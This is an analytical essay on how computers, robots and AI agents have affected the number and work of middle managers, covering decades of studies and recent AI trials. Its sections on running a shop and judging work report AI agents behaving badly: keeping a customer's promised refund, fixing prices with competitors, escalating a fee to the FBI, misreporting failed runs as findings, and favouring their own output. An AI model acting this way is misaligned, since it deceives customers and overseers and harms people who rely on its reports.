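According to Pinsonneault and Kraemer's *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers* (1993), forecasts that computers would take over middle managers' work were based on the idea that these managers mostly carried information between the top of a firm and its operations, and that a computer could carry it instead. The forecasters compared this change with what had happened in factories, where engineers had taken planning away from hourly workers. If managers also settle disputes and judge people,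 the forecasts cover only part of their work.

Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence who later won the Nobel prize in economics, published the essay "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?" in 1960. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, quotes his prediction from the essay that the technical capability of "substituting machines for any and all human functions in organizations" would exist in "much less than twenty-five years", which means before 1985.

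Simon thought firms would keep their managers. They would give computers the work in which the machines had the biggest advantage and leave people the rest, even if computers were better at that too. In his example, computers are a hundred times faster than executives at investment decisions but only ten times faster at handling employees' grievances. Suppose an executive needs 100 hours for an investment decision and ten for a grievance, and a computer needs one hour for either. An hour of computing then saves 100 executive hours on investments but only ten on grievances, so the firm uses its computer for investments and its executives for grievances.

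This works only while computing is scarce. Once the firm can buy as many computer hours as it likes, Restrepo's ceiling applies, and the executive keeps handling grievances only if their hourly wage is less than a tenth of the price of a computer hour.

Simon expected less need for managers to supervise and more need for people to handle non-routine work. Langlois thinks this part of the essay held up remarkably well. Simon's prediction about what computers would be able to do did not hold up, since no computer in 1985 could have settled a grievance.

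### The first twenty years

Myers (1965), in *The Impact of EDP on Management Organization and Managerial Work*, described an early case that supported Leavitt and Whisler's forecast. The parts division of a large American manufacturer began to control the stock of its 25 depots by computer in 1960. Each day the depots sent head office, by air, about 80,000 cards recording what they had received and shipped. Previously a depot's own clerks had kept these records, so its manager knew at once whether he had a part. Now head office knew first, and the depot waited at least five working days for the information.

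The division abolished 25 supervisory posts in the depots and created three at head office. Including a later centralisation of accounting, it cut 460 jobs of all kinds in the field and added 210 at head office. Depot managers could no longer improve their own performance reports before head office saw them, though some welcomed this because they had suspected other managers of doing the same. The division was already centralising for other reasons, so the computer was only partly responsible for these changes.

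Myers also cited a study of eight large companies that found no clear trend towards centralised decision-making. At one bank, for instance, investment decisions no longer had to go to a senior official for review, because the computer now supplied the analysis. Computers had taken decisions away from depot managers but had given bankers of similar rank more authority to make their own.

Leavitt himself soon conceded that the change had not yet come. In about 1966, he and Klahr wrote in *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs* that middle line managers "have not been swept away" and that decisions were not clearly moving to the centre, though information was. They added, fairly, that it was still only 1966, not 1986. The management writer Peter Drucker recalled in the 1970s that experts had expected middle management to disappear by 1980, but that a boom in middle managers had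 begun as they made the prediction and had lasted twenty years. He wrote in *From Middle Management to Knowledge Organization* that very few predictions "have been disproven so fast and so completely". Yet Pinsonneault and Kraemer report that in 1988 he forecast that American firms would lose over 60 per cent of their middle managers.

The studies that Pinsonneault and Kraemer reviewed had conflicting results. These are the main ones that directly examined the number of managers or management levels.

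| Sample | Published | Change that went with computers |
|---|---|---|
| One shoe manufacturer | 1964 | Over 22% more managers, 17% fewer clerks |
| 254 American state and local governments | 1968 | More levels, wider spans for first-line supervisors |
| 19 insurance companies | 1970 | Fewer levels |
| 110 New Jersey manufacturers | 1976 | More levels, more managers, narrower spans |
| 38 small manufacturers | 1977 | More levels |
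| American industries, 1975–85 | 1988 | Fewer managers where computer spending grew |

If the shoe manufacturer had started with 100 clerks and 20 managers, it would have ended with 83 clerks and a little over 24 managers. That is about 13 fewer people across the two groups, with one manager for every 3.4 clerks instead of every five.

Many of these studies are weak. Of those that pointed to fewer managers, only one defined "middle management", so a shop-floor supervisor may count as a middle manager in one study and not in another. Crowston and Malone (1987), in *Information Technology and Work Organization*, also complained that researchers were often vague about what firms did with their computers. This matters because there is no reason to expect a payroll system and electronic mail to affect managers in the same way.

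Pinsonneault and Kraemer suggested that the contradiction arises from differences in who controls the machines. Top managers who decide both how to run the firm and what computers to buy use them to cut middle management, whereas middle managers with the same powers use them to add to their own numbers. The New Jersey study offers some support, since decisions tended to move up when the computer stood at head office and down when it stood in the plant. The parts division also fits, because head office ran its system. The explanation is plausible, but it came after most of the results it explains, and a firm that already wants to cut managers may centralise its computing for that purpose.

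### Osterman on clerks and managers

Osterman (1986), in *The Impact of Computers on the Employment of Clerks and Managers*, used a national survey of computer installations between 1972 and 1978. His data compare industries rather than firms, so they include the work that firms with computers took from rivals in the same industry. He began with two reasons why computers might create office jobs as well as destroy them. Computers lower costs, so firms may sell more and need more staff. They also lead firms to reorganise, which may create work for clerks and managers.

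Over the whole period, the net effect was a substantial fall in both clerical and managerial employment. Osterman found that the losses were largest in the first few years after computers arrived and that employment in both groups then rose, which he took as evidence for reorganisation. The rise alone is not enough to establish this, because customers also take time to respond to lower prices. Under either explanation, the rise made up for only part of the loss.

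With such a pattern, the result of a study depends on its length. Suppose an industry has 1,000 managers, loses 150 in the three years after computers arrive, and then takes on 90 more over the next three. A three-year study would find a fall of 15 per cent, and a six-year study a fall of 6 per cent. In the study of American industries from 1975 to 1985, however, the effects of computers took up to five years to appear in full. Either way, two or three years of data on a new technology are a poor guide to where the number of managers will settle.

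Pinsonneault and Kraemer describe a study of 53 American state employment agencies that found what its researcher called a cascade. Computers freed the lowest managers from routine tasks, their superiors noticed that they had time to spare and handed down some of their own work, and the same thing happened at each level up to the top. This explains why managers stayed busy and why their jobs grew more responsible, but not why a firm would hire more of them after reorganising.

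Brynjolfsson (1991), in *Information Technology and the 'New Managerial Work'*, gave a reason that comes closer. Cheap computing automates routine tasks but also produces far more information than top managers can absorb, so they delegate decisions and pay people for results. Unlike Leavitt and Whisler, who assumed that a chief executive with all the facts would make all the decisions, Brynjolfsson assumed that the chief executive would not have time to.

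### Fewer layers below the chief executive

By the 1990s, newspapers often reported that firms were removing layers of management. In *The Flattening Firm*, Rajan and Wulf (2003) checked this using a pay consultancy's surveys of more than 300 large American companies between 1986 and 1999, which asked who held each senior post and whom they reported to. The average number of managers who reported directly to the chief executive rose from 4.4 in 1986 to 8.2 in 1998. The number of levels between the chief executive and the division heads, the lowest-level managers responsible for profit, fell by more than a quarter.

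These were real changes in the jobs, since division heads who moved closer to the top also received higher pay and larger long-term incentives. Rajan and Wulf read this as delegation. Leavitt and Whisler had correctly expected firms to lose layers of management, but they had also expected decisions to return to the top, which is the opposite of delegation.

Wulf later argued, in "The Flattened Firm: Not as Advertised" (2012), that flattened firms can have more control at the top, because chief executives remove a layer to get closer to the business. With Maria Guadalupe and Hongyi Li, she also found that the number of managers reporting to the chief executive doubled from about five to ten between the mid-1980s and the mid-2000s. Heads of functions such as finance, law and personnel accounted for about three-quarters of the increase, and a firm can add these managers to the chief executive's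 group without removing a layer.

*The Flattening of Corporate Management*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), described the original result as a reduction in the ranks of middle managers. The survey covers only the few dozen posts nearest the top, so it cannot show this for the whole firm. A company could remove an executive vice-president and hire two hundred branch managers in the same year and still appear flatter. The economist Peter Klein concluded from Wulf's work that there was no general trend towards smaller and flatter firms. In *The Myth of the Flattening Hierarchy* (2013), he argued that information technology lowers the cost of both managing people inside a firm and buying from outside, so theory does not predict which way firms will go. He is right about the theory, but "myth" is too strong a word for the flattening that Rajan and Wulf measured near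 the top.

It is also doubtful that computers were the main cause. Guadalupe and Wulf, in *The Flattening Firm and Product Market Competition*, used the same records to compare firms before and after a trade agreement between the United States and Canada lowered tariffs. Firms that the agreement exposed to more competition removed management levels above their division managers and gave the chief executive more direct reports. Because the firms had not chosen the tariffs, this is better evidence of a cause than any of the early computer studies. Computers may still have made it possible to run a flatter firm once competition made it worthwhile.

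### Information and communication

Most of these studies treat computing as one thing, but "The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization" (2014), by Nicholas Bloom, Luis Garicano, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen, separates software that gives people information from networks that make it easy to ask somebody else. In Garicano's model of questions, the software should give workers and local managers more freedom because they can solve more problems themselves, and the networks should give them less because they can pass more problems up.

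The sample was about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. The researchers interviewed plant managers by telephone and asked, for instance, how much a manager could spend on equipment without permission from head office, and who set the pace of work on the shop floor. They matched the answers to a commercial survey of the technology each firm had installed.

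| Technology | What it does | Who it affects | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise resource planning | Puts a firm's data on stock, orders and output in one system | Plant managers | More freedom to decide, wider spans |
| Computer-aided design and manufacturing | Gives workers technical information at the machine | Production workers | More freedom to decide, wider spans |
| Intranets | Connect people within the firm | Both | Less freedom to decide |

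Firms that trust their plant managers might also be more likely to buy planning software, so Bloom and his colleagues looked for differences in technology unrelated to trust. SAP, the leading supplier of planning software, grew up in Walldorf, Germany, and firms further from the town were less likely to use such systems. Network prices also varied between countries because of differences in telecoms regulation. When the researchers used only the differences in technology predicted by distance and regulation, the results became stronger. This is a real improvement on comparing firms that chose their technology freely, although firms near Walldorf may differ from distant ones in other ways.

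The result helps to explain what happened at the parts division and the bank. The depots' cards moved information to head office, and decision-making moved there too. The bank's computer gave an analysis to the person who had to decide, so he no longer needed his superior.

It also means that computers have no single effect on the number of managers. Wider spans reduce the managers needed for a given number of workers. Networks may not reduce them, because people who can ask more easily also ask more often. If answering takes ten minutes instead of fifteen, but workers solve only 40 per cent of problems themselves instead of 60, Garicano's formula gives a span of ten in both cases. The study measured freedom and spans, not how many managers each firm employed, so it does not show the net effect.

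### Robots and managers in Canada

Jay Dixon, Bryan Hong and Lynn Wu did count managers in "The Robot Revolution: Managerial and Employment Consequences for Firms" (2021). They used Canadian customs records to identify firms that imported robots and linked them to official data on their employment from the early 2000s to the mid-2010s. Firms that invested in robots came to employ more people in total, like the French adopters, but fewer managers. The remaining supervisors had more people reporting to them.

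From the hours identity one would expect the reverse, since a larger workforce at the same span needs more managers. Dixon and his colleagues think that robots made the work more uniform. Supervisors spend much of their day checking that people have done a job properly, and a robot welds the same seam each time. Consistent with this, the firms became better at measuring each person's performance and relied more on individual incentive pay. The researchers also found that robot investment was related to improving quality rather than cutting labour costs.

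Middle managers also lost authority, with some decisions moving up the hierarchy and others down to workers. This shift is closer to Leavitt and Whisler's forecast than anything in the records of office computers, but it came two or three decades late and on the factory floor.

As with the French adopters, firms that were already doing well may have been the ones that bought robots, which could explain the extra workers. It explains the smaller number of managers less easily, since growing firms usually hire more of them. But a new owner who wants a leaner firm might buy robots and dismiss managers in the same year, and the loss of managers would then be wrongly attributed to the robots. The result also concerns physical work that a machine makes predictable, and software that drafts reports for a sales team does not make customers more predictable.

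### The count of managers over the same decades

The number of American managers rose while firms installed these machines. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' household survey has used two occupational classifications since the early 1980s, and the number rose under both.

| Year | Group | Share of people in work |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Executive, administrative and managerial | 10.7% |
| 2000 | The same | 14.6% |
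| 2003 | Management occupations | about 10.5% |
| 2022 | The same | about 12% |

The drop between 2000 and 2003 results from a change of definition. The older group included accountants, personnel specialists and others whom the newer classification puts under business and financial work, so comparisons are valid only within the first two rows or within the last two.

In the first period the group grew by 84 per cent, from 10.8 million to 19.8 million people, while total employment grew by 34 per cent. If the group had kept its 1983 share of employment, it would have had about 14.4 million people in 2000, more than five million fewer than it did. Personal computers, electronic mail and planning software reached most large firms during these years.

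People at the time often believed the opposite. Pinsonneault and Kraemer quote a 1988 estimate that information technology had eliminated almost a third of American middle-management jobs, or about two million. *Middle Management Downsizing*, a 1997 article in Management Science, notes that nearly all of the thousand largest American firms claimed to have downsized since the early 1980s. Both claims could be true while the total number of managers rose, if the firms that dismissed managers later hired others or if smaller firms hired them. Dismissals also get more publicity than gradual hiring.

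### Why the number grew

One explanation is that firms became larger and more complicated. Size alone explains little. With a span of seven people per manager, a firm of seven front-line workers has one manager, or 0.14 per worker, and even the largest firm has at most one for every six workers, or 0.17. Replacing every single-team business with a giant corporation would therefore raise the number of managers per worker by only about a sixth, and many Americans already worked for large firms in 1983. Complexity could explain more, because it narrows spans. If the span falls from seven to five, a large firm needs one manager for every four workers instead of every six. But the records that cover spans in this period, such as those of Rajan and Wulf, mostly show them widening, at least near the top.

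Title inflation is plausible but hard to measure. The salary above which an American employer could treat a manager as exempt from overtime stayed the same in cash from 1975 to 2004 while prices more than trebled, so it became steadily cheaper to call somebody a manager. Cohen and colleagues found a fivefold jump in managerial titles just above the threshold, which shows that firms respond to this incentive, but their evidence covers only a narrow band of pay in a later period. If inflated titles were the whole explanation, more than a quarter of the people in the group in 2000 would not really have belonged in it. The household survey also classifies people by the duties they describe, not by title alone.

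The third possibility is that computers changed what there was to manage. Bresnahan and Yin (2016), in *Adoption of New Information and Communications Technologies in the Workplace Today*, concluded that these technologies had raised the demand for well-paid managers and professionals relative to other workers. Part of this relative increase is arithmetic. If an office has 15 managers and 85 clerks, and software removes half of the clerks, managers go from 15 per cent of the staff to 26 per cent even if no managers are hired. But the number of managers also rose, which this arithmetic cannot explain. Either the professionals who replaced the clerks each needed more managing, or firms had more decisions for managers to make. Brynjolfsson's overloaded executives and Osterman's reorganised offices are both versions of the second explanation.

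Of these accounts, only Osterman's is supported by a dated pattern, in which the employment of managers fell first and rose later. It is also compatible with the others, since a reorganised office may employ more professionals and give staff better titles. But his data end in 1978, and no one has shown that the same sequence produced the growth after 1983. Complexity, inflated titles and changes in what there was to manage probably all contributed, but nobody has established how much each mattered.

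### Adopting firms and everyone else

Comparisons between firms can show whether the number of managers rose or fell in firms that bought a technology, and whether managers' spans of control widened. Dixon and his colleagues did this for robots. Rajan and Wulf did it for the top of the hierarchy, but did not tie the changes to computers. To find the cause, researchers need a factor that the firms did not choose, such as a tariff or their distance from SAP's headquarters in Walldorf.

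Even clear evidence of how computers affect the number of managers within firms would not establish their effect on the national total. Suppose that computers led every adopting firm to cut a tenth of its managers. The total could still rise if adopters took customers from firms that had fewer managers to begin with, if customers spent their savings on services that need a lot of managing, or if the technology created new organisations to manage. Computing certainly did create such organisations. By 2022 American employers had around half a million computer and information systems managers, an occupation that did not exist when Leavitt and Whisler wrote. Many of them work for firms that sell computing, so they would not be counted in a study of the firms that buy it.

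## Experiments in which AI does managers' work

Firms choose their own machines, but an experimenter can avoid this selection problem by assigning software at random and comparing the people who get it with those who don't. Most such trials cover one part of a manager's job for a few weeks or months, and the organisation's structure stays the same.

### Coordinating a project

Anyone may read and reuse the code of open-source software. The people who maintain the software write code, but they also answer fault reports, review changes that strangers propose and assign problems to other people. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2025), a Harvard Business School working paper, studied how this mix of work changed when maintainers got GitHub Copilot, an assistant that completes code as the programmer types.

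GitHub, which hosts most open-source projects, gave Copilot free to maintainers whose projects were above a cut-off in a secret ranking. Most others had to pay $10 a month. Maintainers just above the cut-off should differ from those just below it only by luck, so comparing them comes close to a randomised trial. The sample had 50,032 maintainers. Among those who qualified, coding's share of activity on the site rose by 5.4 percentage points, or 12.4 per cent, and project management's share fell by 10 points, or 24.9 per cent. They also worked in projects with 17 fewer collaborators, against a baseline of 22.

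This fits Garicano's model of questions, because a programmer who can ask the software has less need to ask a colleague. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that AI could flatten hierarchies for this reason.

The size of the effect is hard to accept, though. Free access led only about six more maintainers in every hundred to try Copilot. Project management made up about 40 per cent of activity, so even if those six had stopped doing it completely, its average share would have fallen by only about 2.5 points. The reported fall is four times as large. Either GitHub's records missed many users, or maintainers on the two sides of the cut-off differed in some other way. The researchers found no sign that anyone had manipulated the ranking, and two other statistical methods also showed a shift towards coding, so the shift itself is more believable than its reported size.

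The study counts actions, such as closing a fault report, rather than hours. It also covers only public projects, although 45.5 per cent of Copilot use occurred in weeks when the developer had no public activity. The effect on project management peaked in the third quarter and later settled at less than a third of that peak. Frank Nagle, one of the researchers, sees the loss of contact between developers as a drawback. LaMontagne's *Beyond Productivity* reports Nagle's concern that people who stop asking colleagues for help may also lose mentors.

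Ordinary offices changed less. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) describes a trial in which 66 large firms randomly gave some of 7,137 workers Microsoft's AI assistant for email, documents and meetings. Its users spent about two hours less on email each week, but their mix of tasks stayed the same. One likely reason is that a team has to agree to drop a meeting, whereas a programmer can stop asking for help without anyone's agreement. A 2025 review of research on AI and jobs by Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues similarly found that open-source projects had reorganised work around AI while traditional companies often had not, even where individuals became more productive.

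### Choosing staff

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports the largest trial of a managerial task so far. The researchers worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits staff for other companies, and started with 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, 67,056 were eligible, and the researchers assigned each to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The main results come from comparing the 53,660 applications in the first two groups.

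The voice agent told applicants that it was an AI and followed the same guide as the human recruiters. Applicants then took a standardised test. In every case a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test and decided whether to make an offer.

Of every 10,000 applicants, 870 received an offer after a human interview and 973 after an AI interview. Applicants in the AI group were also 18 per cent more likely to start the job and 17 per cent more likely to be in it a month later. Most of both increases came from the extra offers, but people who accepted an offer after an AI interview were also 6 per cent more likely to start. According to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, about 60 per cent of PSG's recruiters had expected the AI's interviews to be of lower quality.

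The increase in job offers does not seem to have come from lower standards, since the additional recruits did not leave sooner and, in a 2026 revision, Jabarian and Henkel report that the people hired were no less productive. They think the AI helped by being consistent. When more than a hundred recruiters each conduct interviews in their own way, some of the apparent differences between applicants are caused by the interviewers.

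Another possible explanation is that decisions improve when the interviewer is not also the judge, which a firm could arrange using only people. Recruiters in the human group reviewed only their own interviews, while those in the AI group judged interviews they had taken no part in. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Five per cent of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and technical faults affected another 7 per cent. Yet 78 per cent of the applicants who had a choice picked the AI. Those who picked it had lower test scores, on average, than those who picked a person. Among applicants who answered a survey, 3.3 per cent reported gender discrimination after an AI interview and 6 per cent after a human one.

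eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters needed about twice as long to review an AI interview as a human one, so AI saves fewer labour-hours than the interviews themselves would have taken. For example, if a recruiter spends 20 minutes on an interview and five minutes reviewing it, but ten minutes reviewing an AI interview, AI saves 15 minutes per interview rather than 20.

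| Per 100 applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewing | 33 hours | none |
| Reviewing | 8 hours | 17 hours |
| Total | 42 hours | 17 hours |
| Offers | 8.7 | 9.7 |
| Recruiter's hours per offer | 4.8 | 1.7 |

On these invented times the AI removes 60 per cent of the recruiters' hours, though it takes over the whole conversation.

Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to PSG after the study ended. He thinks current voice agents suit structured jobs with many applicants. An employer who appoints one department head every few years does not have many interviews to standardise.

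### Supervising people

Several experiments have compared human and algorithmic supervisors. "The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity" (2022), by Bing Bai and four colleagues, describes one in a warehouse of the Chinese company Alibaba. For 15 days, half of the workers received their lists of goods to collect from a machine and the other half from a person. Although the same rule produced both sets of lists, the workers who got theirs from the machine thought the process fairer and picked goods about 16 to 18 per cent more efficiently.

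Since the orders were equivalent, the gain came from who appeared to be giving them, and the result does not show that software plans the work better. Workers may suspect a human dispatcher of keeping the easy lists for friends. The effect could vanish if they began to suspect the algorithm of favouritism too.

In "The Janus Face of Artificial Intelligence Feedback" (2021), Siliang Tong and three colleagues describe an experiment at a financial technology company. They varied separately whether AI or managers produced the feedback and what they told staff about its source. Feedback from AI improved performance more than feedback from managers did, but staff performed worse when they were told that it came from AI. This drop was smaller among long-serving staff.

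Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek of Cornell University found the same kind of resistance in four experiments, published in 2024 as "Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance". In two of them, people came up with ideas while either a person or an algorithm monitored them. Those monitored by the algorithm did worse and complained more. In the largest experiment, 814 people imagined working in a call centre, and more of those under algorithmic surveillance intended to resist it. They objected less when its purpose was to help them improve rather than to grade them.

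There is little evidence on quitting, and none of these experiments followed employees for long enough to count resignations. In a small Canadian study of 2013, "Would You Do as a Robot Commands?", a person or a small robot told volunteers to keep renaming computer files, a task they were free to abandon. Of those instructed by a person, 86 per cent continued to the end, compared with 46 per cent of those instructed by the robot. The volunteers lost nothing by walking out, so the result is weak evidence about people who need the wage.

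Taken together, they suggest that software can assign work without losing workers' consent more easily than it can appraise them.

### Running a shop

Andon Labs, a small company that tests AI agents, began with Vending-Bench, an early 2025 simulation in which a model starts with $500 and has to order stock, set prices and pay a $2 daily fee for a vending machine. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of about $2,200, while the one person who tried it reached $844. But in the worst of its five runs, the same model sold nothing. In one failed run, it closed the business and then tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

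"Project Vend" (2025) describes a later experiment by the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, in which a version of Claude ran a small, real self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude found suppliers, set prices and talked to customers, while Andon's staff restocked the shelves. The shop's value fell from about $1,000 to under $800. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, let customers talk it into discounts, and passed up $100 for a pack of soft drinks available online for $15. It also told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

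Later in 2025, Anthropic tried again with newer models and added an AI chief executive to supervise the AI shopkeeper. Most of the weekly losses ended. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the chief executive tripled refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have made money despite the chief executive. Requiring the shopkeeper to follow a procedure, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price, helped more than the chief executive did. A second shop, in the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal, ended more than $1,000 in debt after journalists persuaded the agents to give the stock away.

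Newer models make more money in simulation. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 ended a simulated year with about $8,000. It promised a customer a refund but kept the money, and it agreed prices with competitors, conduct that would get a human manager dismissed. Andon had told it to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, so the trial shows how the model behaves under a crude target, which often leads people to behave badly too.

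Andon Labs has since opened a shop in San Francisco where an AI agent recruited the human staff. Andon itself is their legal employer.

"AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs" (2024), by Hamza Mudassir and three colleagues based largely at the University of Cambridge, describes a simulation of a chief executive's job. That year, 344 people, including students and senior bank executives, each ran a simulated car company, and so did GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model. A virtual board could dismiss any player. GPT-4o beat the best human players on most measures, including profit and market share, but the board dismissed it sooner. It had tuned the company to normal conditions and coped badly when demand collapsed as it had in the pandemic. The best-performing executives made a similar mistake. The model is now two years out of date, and the game did not require players to persuade a finance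 director or calm a workforce.

### Judging work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research projects. Its researchers marked the results against the standard they set for employees, so a score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models scored 65 per cent in October 2026. They warn that this score means a failed task rather than two-thirds of a success, because a person still has to find and correct every mistake.

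GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of runs could not return an answer. It then mistakenly reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the test in November with six models. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra about 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

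That last result matters most for managers, because a firm that used one of these models to appraise a team of people and AI agents might mark down the better work done by people. The firm would need a person to check the appraisals, so it would save less of a manager's time.

METR, which measures AI ability by how long tasks take people, found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

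These limits can change quickly. Epoch had to drop a basic chart-making task from its October test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The October and November averages also suggest a 17-point rise between successive versions of Claude, if the two rounds are comparable.

### AI measured in human hours

METR's measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Skilled people first do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. Models then attempt the same tasks. Short tasks usually succeed and long ones usually fail, and METR fits a curve to the results. If *h* is the time horizon, the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is

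*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *β* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half whatever *β* is. With a horizon of 27 hours and a *β* of 1, a model would succeed on 90 per cent of three-hour tasks and 25 per cent of 81-hour tasks.

In November 2026, the longest time horizon that METR reported for public models was 27 hours, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

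Single estimates of a model's time horizon are rough. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a wide 95 per cent confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few very long tasks. In January she had predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year.

The time horizon describes the difficulty of a task, and a model with a horizon of 27 hours may finish in far less time or save its user far fewer hours. METR (2026) notes that measuring the saving would require records of how long people spend writing instructions, waiting and checking the output. METR also reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that performance drops substantially when people assess the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. Settling a grievance may take a manager one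 hour, but no automatic check can confirm that she settled it well, so an employer cannot tell from the time horizon whether to give that task to software.

### People who supervise agents

Handing work to an agent creates a small managerial job. Suppose that a task would take a person *t* hours, the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and checking the result takes *c* hours. If the agent fails, the person does the task from the beginning. The expected time is *c* + (1 − *p*)*t*, so delegating saves time only if *c* is less than *pt*. For a 27-hour task:

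| Agent's chance of success | Check takes 3 hours | Check takes 10 hours | Check takes 15 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.5 hours | 23.5 hours | 28.5 hours |
| 80% | 8.4 hours | 15.4 hours | 20.4 hours |
| 95% | 4.4 hours | 11.4 hours | 16.4 hours |

As agents improve, nearly all the labour left for people is checking the agents' work. Whether a person can supervise one agent or fifty then depends on how easily they can tell good work from bad.

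Supervising AI sometimes takes very little human labour in software. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, wrote in "Rewriting Bun in Rust" (2026) that one engineer supervised Claude while it translated about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days. Reading them all at 500 lines an hour would have taken over 1,000 hours, so the engineer must have relied mostly on automatic tests. Translation is a favourable case, since the old program shows what the new one should do. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had also bought Bun before the rewrite.

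In October 2026, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, according to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet". The figure does not measure the hours people spent, because it counts a person who typed one instruction the same as one who rewrote half the change.

Like Nasmyth's mechanics, these engineers do not direct other people, so they do not count as managers. If two engineers with agents can do the work of a team of seven, their employer will also need fewer team leaders, as a warehouse would if robots replaced half of its front-line workers.

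### Trust, responsibility and reorganisation

Every applicant in the recruitment trial knew that a person would make the decision, and their acceptance of the voice agent may depend on that. Two studies by Zhou and colleagues, cited in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, found that applicants rejected by an AI thought better of the organisation if a human manager then reviewed the decision. Workers who trust an algorithm's rota for 15 days may also lose that trust later, because they have probably not yet needed to ask for a day off for something like a funeral.

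The trials kept people responsible, often for good reasons. PSG's recruiters made the offers, Andon Labs employs the shop's staff, and Anthropic paid for the metal cubes. Experimenters could not easily hold a model accountable for its decisions, since it has no salary to lose and nobody can sue it. The simulated shopkeeper kept a simulated customer's refund. In a real shop, somebody would have to deal with the complaint, and an owner who could not explain the decision might want a person to approve the next one. That approval takes labour-hours that the experiments do not measure.

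The trials also leave out some of the work that most affects employees. *Skill Deprioritization*, an article in Management Science, lists the basic problems of organising as dividing tasks, allocating them, providing information, distributing rewards and managing exceptions. The warehouse experiment covered allocating tasks, and the programming study partly covered providing information. None of the experiments with employees let software decide their pay or dismiss them. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that more than 70 per cent of experiments on generative AI used simple, well-defined tasks.

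Reorganising a firm takes longer than a trial lasts. The industries Osterman studied cut managers for several years after computers arrived and then added some back, so a six-month experiment would have captured only the start of the change. Firms have started to rearrange work around AI, and *Humans in the Loop* (2026), an MIT study of more than twenty companies, traces how their early experiments changed workers' roles. But these companies chose their own experiments, so it is harder to tell what caused the changes than it would be in a randomised trial.

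PSG's trial ended before the firm had to decide what to do with the time saved, the decision that would matter most to its recruiters. On the invented times above, about 52 recruiters could handle the applicants who previously required 131. The firm could dismiss the other 79, have them interview applicants it used to screen out, or lower its prices to win new clients.

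## Payrolls, job advertisements and surveys since 2022

Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, many employers have had to decide what to do with staff whose time software can save, a question PSG's trial left open. Payroll and employment records are the best evidence of what they decided, because they count people employers actually paid. Job advertisements are weaker evidence, since a firm can post one and hire nobody, and announcements and opinion surveys are weaker still.

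### The official count of managers

The United States has more managers now than in 2022, on every official measure that covers the period.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer survey | 9.86 million (May 2022) | 11.13 million (May 2025) | +13% |
| Household survey, everyone in management | 20.73 million (January 2025) | 20.92 million (January 2026) | +1% |
| Household survey, full-time employees | 14.91 million (2022) | 15.59 million (2025) | +4.5% |
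| Full-time financial managers | 1.27 million (2022) | 1.37 million (2025) | +8% |
| Full-time computer and information systems managers | 732,000 (2022) | 636,000 (2025) | −13% |

In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employer survey, management jobs grew much faster than jobs overall, which grew by about 5 per cent. But the May 2025 estimate combines six rounds of responses going back to November 2022, so a wave of dismissals in early 2025 would hardly have affected it.

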